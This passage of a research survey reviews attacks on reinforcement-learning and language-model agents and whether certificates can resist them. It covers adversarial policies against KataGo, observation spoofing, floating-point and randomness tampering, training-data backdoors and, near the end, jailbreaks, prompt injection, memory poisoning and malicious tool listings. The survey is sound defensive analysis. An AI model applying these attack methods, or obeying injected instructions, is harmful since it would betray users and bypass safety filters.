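An attacker can also aim to look normal instead of keeping the changes small. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks that are undetectable in the information-theoretic sense "even for large budgets". The idea is that the agent's observations follow the same statistics as they would without an attack, so no test on them can reveal the attacker.

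In Pong, an attacker could run a second copy of the game, feed the agent's moves into it, and show the agent that copy's screen. Each frame would be a genuine Pong frame and follow correctly from the last, but the agent would be moving the real paddle in response to the wrong ball. The false frames can differ from the true ones by any amount, so the attack can exceed the norm limit, and each frame could still receive a normal certificate for its action, as with the spoofed certificates described earlier. If the attacker's changes add up to less than $B$, policy smoothing covers them, because its theorem doesn't restrict how the attacker chooses them. Otherwise the defender needs a source of information that the attacker doesn't control, such as a second camera or the score.

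Attack strength can also vary with the situation. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use this to make training easier. Their example is an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. If an attacker scrambles everything the agent perceives on the bridge, no amount of training will help. They therefore require an attack to leave part of the reward within reach:

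$$Q_{\text{attack}}(s,a)\ \ge\ Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\,\big[Q_{\text{clean}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big]$$

Each $Q$ is the reward a policy can earn when it has adapted as well as possible to the conditions, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If the agent could earn 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst attack, it must still be able to earn at least 44 under an attack with $\alpha=0.3$.

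By definition, such attacks are a subset of the allowed perturbations. A certificate for the full set therefore covers them, as does one with a large enough episode budget if the attacks are on observations. The attacks are also weakest where mistakes matter most, the opposite of what a hostile attacker would choose. Schott and colleagues report that agents trained against such attacks, with a moderate $\alpha$, stayed robust over a wide range of attack strengths and did better than agents trained at one fixed strength. That makes the method useful for training, but the result is not evidence about whether real attackers leave the set.

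### Opponents who leave the sensor alone

The attacks that cause the most trouble for observation certificates leave the victim's observations accurate. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies* that a pedestrian can't add noise to chosen pixels of a car's camera image or make a building disappear, and that a trader can't edit other people's orders. But both can choose how to act, and the victim will see the result.

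Gleave and colleagues tested this idea on simulated robots that play simple contact sports. Other researchers had trained the robots for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps by self-play, in which an agent practises against earlier versions of its opponent. Gleave and colleagues kept each trained robot's policy fixed and trained an attacker against this victim for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. This took about eight hours on four processor cores. The attacker could watch the victim's actions but had no access to its network.

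In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The normal blocker wins 47% of the time, compared with 86% for the adversarial blocker. The adversarial blocker stays on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent from the runner by fixing that part of its input at a typical starting position. The blinded runner beat the adversary 99% of the time, though its win rate against the normal blocker fell from 53% to 22%. The adversary was therefore winning by influencing what the runner saw. A blocker that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the result.

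The attack was less effective in other games. In sumo wrestling between humanoid robots, a player who falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead of lying down. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than a normal opponent did. The attack did poorly when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the adversary had fewer ways to influence the victim, which saw 15 numbers describing the adversary's joints instead of 24.

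Training the runners further against the adversary cut its win rate from 87% to about 10%. But new adversaries trained against the improved runners won at least as often as the original had, by lying down and tripping the runner. The extra training removed one weakness, since the adversary now had to make physical contact, but it didn't make the runners hard to beat.

### A superhuman Go program

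The robots in these experiments were not especially good at their games, and stronger agents might be harder to fool. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

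The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. They trained an adversary in games against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and then using stronger ones. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

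A second adversary, trained against the patched program, took far more compute than the first, about 14% of what KataGo's own training used, or 2,223 days on a single graphics processor. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the end, sometimes until one move before the capture. This adversary also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original, unpatched KataGo searching with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the best humans. With 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

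The adversary loses to amateur Go players. It also did badly against other strong programs, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. But the strategy transferred very well once a person understood it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other people have used the same strategy against ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. An attacker could therefore develop a strategy on a public program and use it against a private one.

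### Three defences for Go

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways to repair the weakness. KataGo's developer had already begun the first in December 2022, starting a small share of the program's practice games (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent) from positions where the ring attack was under way. The resulting networks resisted the original adversary. But after Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further against a network from May 2023, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000.

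Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo that had received more of this training, and found another ring attack that worked. They also found a new "gift" adversary, which sets up a position where KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to recapture one. The rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives.

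The second defence alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. KataGo usually learned to beat the latest adversary more than 95% of the time, but the final version lost to new adversaries.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that this might explain why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, to roughly the level of the best human players, but the ring attack still worked. They now suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since an agent that practises only against itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

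| Defence | Adversary trained afterwards | Visits per move by the defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 network) | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 network) | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024 network) | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
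| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences gave some protection. The separately trained adversary needed less than 5% of the defended program's training compute to win at 512 visits, but it almost never won at 4,096. Stopping any one fixed attack also took little compute. It was harder to find enough different attacks to train against, which took 18 times as much compute as the defence itself. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program, though people could still carry out several of the attacks by hand.

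### Why a smoothing certificate would not have helped

Suppose a defender had certified the runner in You Shall Not Pass with policy smoothing, and assume for simplicity that adding noise to the runner's observations didn't affect its play. The defender measures a 53% win rate against the normal blocker. The adversarial blocker doesn't falsify the runner's observations, so the total perturbation is zero. For $B=0$, the theorem guarantees a 53% win rate, but the runner wins only 14% of games against the adversarial blocker.

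This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the blocker is part of the game, so the measured 53% doesn't apply to a different blocker. Likewise, a Pong agent certified against the scripted opponent might lose most of its rallies to an opponent who found a serve it couldn't handle.

A certificate for each action would not have protected KataGo from the ring attack either. It guarantees that KataGo would choose the same move if its input showed the board slightly wrong. During the attack the input was correct, and the guarantee can hold even when the move is a blunder. The norm is also a poor fit for Go. If the network's input uses 0 for an empty point and 1 for a stone, adding a single stone has an $\ell_2$ size of at least 1, so a certificate with a smaller radius covers only the current position.

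Proofs about dynamics are closer to what is needed, because they can treat an opponent's moves as a disturbance. A robust MDP could allow the opponent any legal move in every state, so the worst case would be the best possible opponent. The guarantee would then be an upper bound on exploitability. This bound is infeasible to compute for Go, but the attacks give a lower bound. If each player plays both colours equally often, optimal play by both gives each a 50% win rate. KataGo won 2.7% of its games against the attack at 4,096 visits, so its exploitability at that setting is at least about 47 percentage points out of a possible 50.

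### Coordinated attacks on a team

Some attacks go further and take over some of the agents being defended. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on teams of units in the video game StarCraft II. The attacker picks one unit at random and forces it to take the worst action for the team. Its teammates would normally respond, for example by healing it or moving to protect it. The attacker estimates which teammates would change their behaviour most and overrides their actions for the next three steps.

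The attacker also uses a second network to predict how much damage an attack would do over the coming steps, and it tends to wait until the predicted damage is large. In most of the tests it could attack twice per battle, for a total of eight attacked steps.

Without an attack, a standard team won 98.7% of its battles on average over six maps. Random interference lowered this to 78.6%, an earlier method that attacks one unit at a time lowered it to 69.6%, and the coordinated attack lowered it to 39.4%, and to about 10% on one map. Lee and colleagues then trained teams against their own attack. These teams won 93.4% of battles under it, and about as many under the two older attacks. The attackers in these tests were new but used the same method as in training. The Go results are a reason to wait for an attack designed to beat the new defence before relying on the 93.4% figure.

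Certificates for observations don't apply here, because every unit sees the battlefield correctly. The ReCePS certificate for changed actions comes closest to applying, but the gap in its proof matters because this attacker watches the battle to choose when to attack and which targets to hit. The "lightning does not strike twice" model, which lets the environment deviate from its normal behavior at most $k$ times, would describe the attack well. An analyst could use it to certify a team in a very small game.

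### Nobody certified these agents

As defenders of certification point out, nobody had certified the robot, Go and StarCraft agents against opponents or hijacked teammates. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, for example, describes adversarial policies as "a different threat model from ours". Tseng and colleagues add that it isn't obvious what robustness should mean for a Go program, because there is no natural equivalent of a small ball around an image. They settled for three informal standards. A robust program should not make losing blunders that a person would avoid, should require a lot of compute to train an adversary against, and should be able to overcome its weaknesses by searching more.

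The reply defends the theorems, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to rely on a certificate. KataGo had no certificate, and no existing method could have produced a useful one. A proof about noisy inputs would not have made it any less vulnerable to the ring attack. The reply is more convincing when the attacker can only manipulate the sensor, as when a faked satellite signal has to stay within an alarm's tolerance.

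None of these experiments shows how often real attackers leave the certified set. Researchers carried out nearly all of the attacks described here, and they publish the ones that work. Records of attacks on deployed systems would be better evidence, if the operators had kept both the true observations and the ones the system received. Analysts could then check whether each attacker had altered the observations at all and, if so, whether the change was within a certifiable limit. Even good records would be biased, because an attack like those of Franzmeyer and colleagues might never be noticed, and an attack that failed against a robust agent might never be reported.

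A contest could avoid some of this bias. The organisers would give independent teams a goal, realistic access and a fixed budget of money and time, with no limit on the size of any perturbation. Half the teams would attack a certified agent and half an ordinary one. The organisers would count how many successful attacks stayed inside the certified set, and compare the least money and time needed to succeed against each agent. The certificate would have been worth having if the teams facing the certified Pong agent had to build a second copy of the game and take over the whole video feed, but it would have given its owner almost no protection if they shifted the screen by two pixels and succeeded with as little money and time as the other teams.

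## Whether the certified system is the one that is deployed

An attacker who stays inside the certified set can still succeed if the deployed system differs from the one in the proof. A proof concerns a mathematical object, such as a network that computes with exact numbers or a game with known probabilities, and engineers always deploy something slightly different. Researchers have documented failures caused by mismatches in the dynamics, arithmetic, random noise, simulator and training data. Each can be repaired, though some repairs require substantial resources.

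### A network proved without its aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second it either reports "clear of conflict" or advises a turn to the left or right, at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Its designers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes. The system chooses a network based on its last advice and the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. That network takes as input the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft.

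*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of these networks by searching for inputs that violate them. If the search rules out every violation, the property holds. The weighted sums in a network are linear equations, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm, handles well. The ReLUs are harder because each either passes its input on or outputs zero, so 300 of them give $2^{300}$ combinations. Reluplex starts with values that may not match what the ReLUs would output, then corrects them one ReLU at a time. It examines the two cases separately only for a ReLU that needs repeated correction.

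One property concerns an aircraft that is straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and approaching, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. Katz and colleagues proved that none of the 42 networks they tested for this property reports "clear of conflict" in that situation. The proofs took about eight hours in total and cover every input in the range, but they don't show that the aircraft will miss each other. At those speeds the gap shrinks by at least 1,940 feet per second, so in less than 0.7 seconds the aircraft are within 500 feet, which counts as a near-collision. In that time, the sharpest turn moves an aircraft about 12 feet sideways.

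Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop. They made generous assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their method works backwards from every possible near-collision:

1. Divide the near-collisions into boxes, here about 1.27 million, by position, speed, heading and last advice.
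2. For each box, calculate exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Divide those earlier states into grid cells, run the networks once per cell, and keep the cells where they would have given the advice that leads to the near-collision.
4. Repeat until no cells are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system switches on.

If the search gets back to a starting state, Bak and Tran replay the encounter with the original networks, without rounding to a grid. If the near-collision disappears, they make the grid finer and try again.

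The search usually found real failures in under a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the likely cause was an input angle that jumps from −180 to 180 degrees when the intruder is directly behind. A proof that covers one decision at a time could easily miss either fault. Even so, *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) still cites the ACAS Xu proofs as a sign that the technique could verify real-world networks.

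Closed-loop analysis solves this problem, and it was practical here. Bak and Tran proved the system safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second in 32 minutes on a large server. But those speeds are around the speed of sound, faster than almost any drone flies, and at 964 feet per second they found another failure. An operator could check the speed during flight and ignore the certificate outside the proven range, but would then need another way to avoid collisions.

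The proof applies to a modified system that rounds its inputs to the grid before running the networks, so the operator would have to deploy the rounding too. The proof also checks for near-collisions only once a second, but two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each can cross the whole danger zone in 0.42 seconds. Bak and Tran say that widening the sets of states would close this gap. Like other grid methods, this one could not handle as many inputs as Pong's pixels.

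### Rounding errors

Most proofs about networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and a policy moves the paddle up if $100+0.4+0.4-100$ is more than 0.5. The exact answer is 0.8, so the paddle should move up. Adding from left to right, the computer rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends with 0, so the paddle does not move. If it adds the two small numbers first, it rounds 100.8 to 101 and ends with 1, so the paddle moves up. Real computers keep about 7 or 16 digits, but a network may add millions of numbers, and different chips and software add them in different orders.

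Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point error to defeat certificates for image classifiers. They darkened a certified image until the certificate only just held, found the permitted change that brought the network closest to another label, and then added random changes of less than a millionth of the brightness range. In tests on 64 images with five standard ways of running the network, the label changed inside the certified region in 82 of the 320 cases. A fast but less accurate routine accounted for 32 of the 82.

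In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) attacked images without darkening them first. They moved each image towards the nearest different label until the change was almost as large as the computed radius, then tried many nearby combinations of rounded numbers. Rounding can also make a change look smaller than it is, so for linear classifiers they counted successes by the change's true size as well.

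| Certified system | Success rate, size computed with rounding | Success rate, true size |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | About 50% | About 5% |
| Linear classifiers of handwritten digits (highest of 45) | 23% | 0.2% |
| Neural network, certified by an exact solver | 16% | Not tested |
| Neural network, certified by output bounds | 2.6% | Not tested |

All of these rates should be zero. But most attackers would gain little from such errors, because anyone who can make a change of size 1 can probably make one of size 1.0000001. The errors are more dangerous when the attacker supplies the network. Jia and Rinard built a network that magnified its own rounding errors, and a verifier wrongly certified it. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius doesn't solve the problem, since Jin and colleagues constructed a classifier for which a margin of 0.1 was too small.

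The sound fix is to compute with intervals, as interval bound propagation does, and always round the lower end down and the upper end up. In the three-digit example, $100+0.4$ becomes the interval from 100 to 101, and the final answer lies between 0 and 2. That range includes values on both sides of 0.5, so the verifier issues no certificate. When Jin and colleagues computed radii this way for random linear classifiers, their attack never succeeded.

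Accounting for rounding error in a proof widens the bounds, so fewer certificates can be issued. Jia and Rinard add that such a proof is valid only for a particular way of running the network, so switching to a faster routine or a less precise chip can invalidate it. Exact arithmetic would avoid the wider bounds, but Katz and colleagues say it is at least ten times slower than ordinary arithmetic. They used ordinary arithmetic with checks on the accumulated error, and acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct result, so rounding error could also invalidate their ACAS Xu proofs.

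### Noise that differs from the proof's

A policy smoothing certificate holds only for the noise used to compute it. If an engineer later halves the noise from $\sigma$ to $\sigma/2$ to get smoother play, an attack budget of $\sigma$ becomes twice the noise level. For an agent that still wins 95% of its games when not attacked, the guaranteed win rate under attack falls from 74% to 36%.

An attacker might also tamper with the source of the noise. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, altered a widely used random-number generator so that its noise was no longer Gaussian, then computed certified radii for 500 small photographs. The most extreme version made all the noise positive, which increased the radius to at least 1.5 times its original size for 28% of the images and to 81 times for one of them. A subtler version increased it to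 at least 1.5 times for 9% of the images. The official tests of randomness reliably detected this subtler version only when they examined more than 100,000 bits, although the recommended minimum for the most sensitive tests is 100. The classifier's accuracy hardly changed, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the attack.

An attacker who can rewrite a random number generator might also be able to replace the policy. Dahiya and colleagues defend their assumption by citing a generator that the US National Security Agency weakened and a major security company then made its default.

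The repair is to use a cryptographic random number generator and test that the noise is Gaussian. Dahiya and colleagues warn that a secure generator can need several thousand processor instructions per number, which is too slow for many machine-learning systems, and that the official tests take hours. In policy smoothing, an agent that adds noise to one 84 by 84 frame per move needs 7,056 random numbers. At 3,000 instructions each, generating them takes less than a hundredth of a second on one processor core. CROP-LoAct, which averages over 10,000 noisy copies of a four-frame input, would need nearly five minutes per move.

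### Simulators and real opponents

In policy smoothing, the win rate $p$ depends on both the opponent and the simulator's mix of starting positions. Wu and colleagues likewise define CROP's certified reward for one transition function and one distribution of starting states.

Suppose a Pong agent, with its noise on, wins 99% of rallies that begin with a slow serve and 75% of those that begin with a fast one. In the simulator, one serve in six is fast, so $p$ is 95% and the guarantee for $B=\sigma$ is 74%. The real opponent serves fast half the time, which lowers $p$ to 87% even without an attack. The guarantee against this opponent is therefore only 55%, and the 74% computed in the simulator does not hold.

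Bak and Tran's simulations of ACAS Xu show how much the mix of encounters can affect the number of near-collisions. They ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters, using the same set of networks and the same model of horizontal flight throughout. Batches averaged 17 near-collisions when both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, but only 0.07, about 240 times fewer, when the vertical gap between them was closing. Simulation also missed some types of failure entirely. In 150 million encounters at equal altitude, no aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second had a near-collision, but the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

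A defender who can bound the mismatch can correct for it by lowering $p$. Suppose that, in every state, the simulator's next-state distribution is within 0.001 of the real one in total variation distance. Over 100 steps, the probability of any outcome can differ by at most about 0.095, which lowers $p$ to 85.5% and the guarantee for $B=\sigma$ to 52%. Over 1,000 steps, it can differ by up to 0.63, and the guarantee is close to worthless. This correction doesn't help CROP-LoRE, whose search covers only a deterministic environment.

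Measuring $p$ again in the real environment is often better. If the agent wins 285 of 300 real rallies with its noise on and no attacker present, the defender can be 95% confident that $p$ is at least 92%, which gives a guarantee of about two thirds. This takes much less work than playing 10,000 real games, but for a car or a drone even 300 trials may be slow and dangerous.

The mix can also change after deployment, so the defender needs to keep checking it. If the win rate fell from 95% to 87%, a statistical test designed for this fall, with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, would take about 100 rallies on average to detect it. Until then, the agent would be playing with an invalid certificate. The alarm also wouldn't show whether the cause was a new opponent or an attack, since both lower the win rate. Counting fast serves would reveal the change sooner and identify its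 cause, but only if the defender had thought to count them.

### Poisoned training data

A certificate computed on a trained network holds even if somebody tampered with the training data, but only for the perturbations it covers. Suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor that makes a Pong agent lose when a white square of 3 by 3 pixels appears in the corner of the screen. The square is far outside any useful $\ell_2$ budget, so the certificate does not cover it. The defender's test games never show the square, so the measured win rate looks normal.

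The risk is greatest in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns entirely from recorded episodes. *CS-GBA* (2026) notes that the usual safeguards in offline methods assume honest data, and that a small fraction of malicious data can manipulate the policy. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops a more efficient attack and also concludes that current offline algorithms are fragile.

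*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first certificates against attackers who add or remove training episodes. The method divides the recorded episodes into groups, 50 for example, and trains a separate policy on each group. A fixed formula assigns each episode to a group using only that episode's contents, so adding or removing one episode affects only one group. At each step, the 50 policies vote on the action.

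If 34 policies vote for "up", 12 for "down" and 4 for "stay", an attacker who corrupts 10 of the groups can narrow the count to 24 against 22 at most, and the paddle still moves up. Corrupting 11 could produce a tie. In general, the action is safe from $K$ changes to the dataset if it leads by more than $2K$ votes. Replacing an episode counts as two changes, because it removes one episode and adds another. The attacker may put anything in the new episode, so the certificate needs no norm to limit the size of the change.

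COPA can also add up the votes from the last few steps. This helped in Freeway, where the right action rarely changes between steps, but in Breakout and a driving task it was often worse than a fresh vote at each step. To certify the total reward, COPA searches every game that a poisoned policy could play. This search requires a deterministic environment, as CROP-LoRE does, and also a fixed starting state.

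The defender has to train 50 networks, each on a fiftieth of the data, and run all of them. Even a unanimous vote of 50 is guaranteed against only about 24 changes, or 12 replaced episodes, which is about 0.1% of a 10,000-episode dataset. Splitting the data into more groups would raise this limit but leave less data for each policy. The certificate also assumes that nobody tampers with the agent's observations during play. The team warns users not to "blindly trust" the guarantee if an attacker could change many episodes or the training algorithm.

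Newer work on classifiers covers training and test-time attacks together. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) considers an attacker who can alter a limited number of training examples, change the contents and label of each by a limited amount, and perturb the test input. The defence applies randomized smoothing to the training set and test input together, as one large input. It draws a random sample of the training examples, adds noise to their contents and labels, trains a model on the result, and applies the model to a noisy copy of the test input. After many repetitions, it returns the most likely label.

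To certify that answer, Rose and Oprea limit how far the attack can move the distribution of these random inputs, using the $f$-divergences that ReCePS also uses. They group the random samples by the number $j$ of corrupted examples they contain:

$$D_f(\text{attacked}\,\|\,\text{original})\ \le\ \sum_j \beta_j\,\delta_j$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the probability that a sample contains $j$ corrupted examples, and $\delta_j$ is the largest divergence that $j$ corrupted examples and the altered test input can cause. If 10 of 10,000 examples are corrupted and each sample has 500 draws, about 61% of samples contain no corrupted example. The noise limits the damage in the rest. One bound covers both kinds of attack, so a defender can calculate how much protection against test-time changes remains after a given amount of poisoning. Earlier poisoning certificates covered only particular combinations of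 attack and noise, and each new combination needed its own derivation.

A policy that chooses among a few actions is also a classifier, so the same method could in principle certify single actions, with each recorded episode as one training example. The main obstacle would be training time. Ordinary training with noise took 13 hours per Pong agent in the CAMP experiments. At that rate, training a thousand agents to vote would take about a year and a half on a single graphics processor.

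## Whether language-model agents can be certified

Most of the policies discussed so far choose among a few moves or control a few motors, but a growing number of agents use a large language model (LLM) as their policy. Such an agent takes a request in plain language, reads emails and web pages, and calls tools, which are functions that send a message, search a database or pay a bill. Its observation is all the text it has read so far, and its action is the text it writes next, including any tool calls.

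In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model complies, even though its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material the agent reads. Suppose Alice asks her agent to summarise her inbox, and one email tells the agent to forward her bank statements to a stranger. The model receives Alice's request and the email as one stream of text, and may follow the instructions in either.

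The assumptions behind the earlier certificates fit language-model agents badly. Text has no natural measure of a small change. Deleting "not" from "do not pay this invoice" reverses its meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. Smoothing can't be applied directly either, because a model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list, and *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that Gaussian noise is ill-defined for them.

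An attacker who sends an email writes the whole message, so they have no reason to make only a small change. Agents may take hundreds of steps, and a guarantee for each step weakens over a long episode, as the guarantee from policy smoothing does. The agent also shares its environment with sellers, advertisers and other agents who respond to its behavior, so a success rate measured today may not hold next month.

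### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, avoided the need for a norm by counting added tokens. Their method, erase-and-check, strengthens a safety filter, which is a model that labels prompts as harmful or safe. Many automated jailbreaks add a string of gibberish to the end of a harmful request. To defend against additions of up to $d$ tokens, the procedure works as follows:

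1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter on what remains. Repeat with the last two tokens, and so on up to $d$.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of these versions.

If the attacker added at most $d$ tokens, one of the versions is the original request. So if the filter flags the original, the procedure also flags the attacked prompt, whatever the attacker added. With 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "safe", this gives

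$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[\text{erase-and-check}(P+\alpha)\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_P\big[\text{filter}(P)\big]\quad\text{for every } \alpha \text{ of at most } d \text{ tokens}$$

where $P$ is a harmful request and $\alpha$ is the addition. A filter built on the open model Llama 2 flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests, and a small classifier trained for the purpose flagged all of the 120 it was tested on. These are also the certified rates under attack, for any $d$.

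A larger $d$ takes more time and can cause more false alarms, because the filter checks more versions of each prompt and may wrongly flag any of them. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the Llama 2 version still labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly. Guarding against other forms of attack takes many more checks. If the attacker can insert one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere, a 100-token prompt needs about 1,800 checks instead of 21. If the attacker can scatter up to six tokens through the prompt, it needs about 1.3 billion. Even on the short prompts in the experiments, the small classifier took 28 seconds per prompt to check for six scattered tokens.

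The guarantee holds against an attacker who knows the filter and the procedure. Repeated attempts can still succeed if the filter's answers vary at random, as Llama 2's do. If the filter misses a particular request 8% of the time, an attacker who submits it ten times could have up to a 57% chance of getting through at least once without violating the certificate.

The certificate doesn't cover attackers who reword the request or spread it over several messages. It also works poorly against prompt injection, where the harmful instruction may be ten words in a web page of thousands. To isolate those words, the procedure would have to erase nearly the whole page. Even then, the filter might not flag them, because "send the report to this address" is harmless when it comes from the user.

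### Bounds for conversations, memories and tools

Later researchers have tried to cover more of what an agent does. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) bounds the probability that this defence stops an attack that adds a suffix to the prompt. The bound assumes that an attack works with probability at most $\varepsilon$ once at least $k$ characters of its suffix have changed. If the attack fails on each copy with probability 90%, it fails on a majority of five copies with probability 99%. The assumption is plausible for a gibberish suffix, which a few typing errors can ruin. But an attacker who knows the defence could write the suffix in ordinary sentences, which remain readable with typing errors, and $\varepsilon$ might then be close to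 1.

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) covers a whole conversation. The attacker sees the conversation so far before writing each message, but the message must be within about five character edits of a reference message. If each turn stays safe with probability at least $p$ whatever the attacker does, then all $k$ turns stay safe with probability at least $p^k$. For $p=0.95$, this lower bound is about 60% for ten turns and 8% for fifty.

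The paper proposes to improve on this with a property called safety persistence, which means that from any safe state, with probability at least $\beta$, the conversation stays safe and keeps most of its distance from unsafe states. According to the paper, the resulting bound of $\beta^k$ is better whenever $\beta$ is larger than $p$, which can't happen because staying safe and keeping a distance is never more likely than just staying safe. For one model, the experiments gave 0.79 for $\beta$ and 0.78 for $p$, a difference small enough to be estimation error.

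The best certified bounds, for GPT-4o, were 55% over five turns and 32% over ten. They are based on about 100 samples for each of four clusters drawn from safe conversations, so an attacker who steers the model into unfamiliar conversations could do more damage than the samples suggest. Liu, Chong and colleagues also tested Crescendo, an attack that begins with innocent questions and escalates. GPT-4o stayed safe for five turns in 78% of the trials, but this is a test result, not a certified bound, because Crescendo writes new messages that fall outside the certified set.

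For agents, limiting the number of documents an attacker controls is more realistic than limiting the number of characters. *SMSR* (2026) considers an agent that stores notes from past conversations and retrieves the most relevant ones. The attacker may control a limited number of the retrieved notes. The defence adapts randomised ablation, which hides random parts of the input and measures how the results vary. Suppose the agent retrieves ten notes, answers many times using three random notes each time, and takes the most common answer. One poisoned note appears in 30% of the samples, so an answer with more than 80% of the votes keeps its majority whatever the note contains. As with COPA's votes over training data, the guarantee holds whatever the attacker writes, but only if the limit on the number of entries holds. If the agent writes a note after every conversation, an attacker could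 create many entries by talking to it often.

*CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) takes a different approach and certifies the decision to act. It applies to software that approves or blocks a tool call after reading a structured record. Suppose a transaction has a risk score of 0.46. The limit is 0.60 if the score came from a credit check and 0.52 if it came from a sanctions check. The record names the credit check, but that label may be wrong, and the score may be out of date by up to 0.10. Either error alone is harmless, because a score of 0.56 is still below 0.60 and a score of 0.46 is still below 0.52. With both errors, the true score could be 0.56, which exceeds the correct limit of 0.52. CAGE checks every combination of label and score within the declared error bounds, and sends the case to a person if any combination is unsafe.

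This guarantee holds against an attacker who knows the rule and chooses the worst permitted errors, but it covers only one decision at a time. On card-transaction data, the exact version approved 57% of decisions without human review. Delattre and colleagues state that multi-step runs and resistance to prompt injection remain uncertified.

### A certificate of failure

*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) certifies how badly an agent can do when it picks tools from a public registry where anyone can publish. In each of ten rounds, another language model sees which tool the agent chose in the previous round, then adds five misleading tools with labels such as "official" in their descriptions. The agent passes a trial only if it picks a suitable tool in every round.

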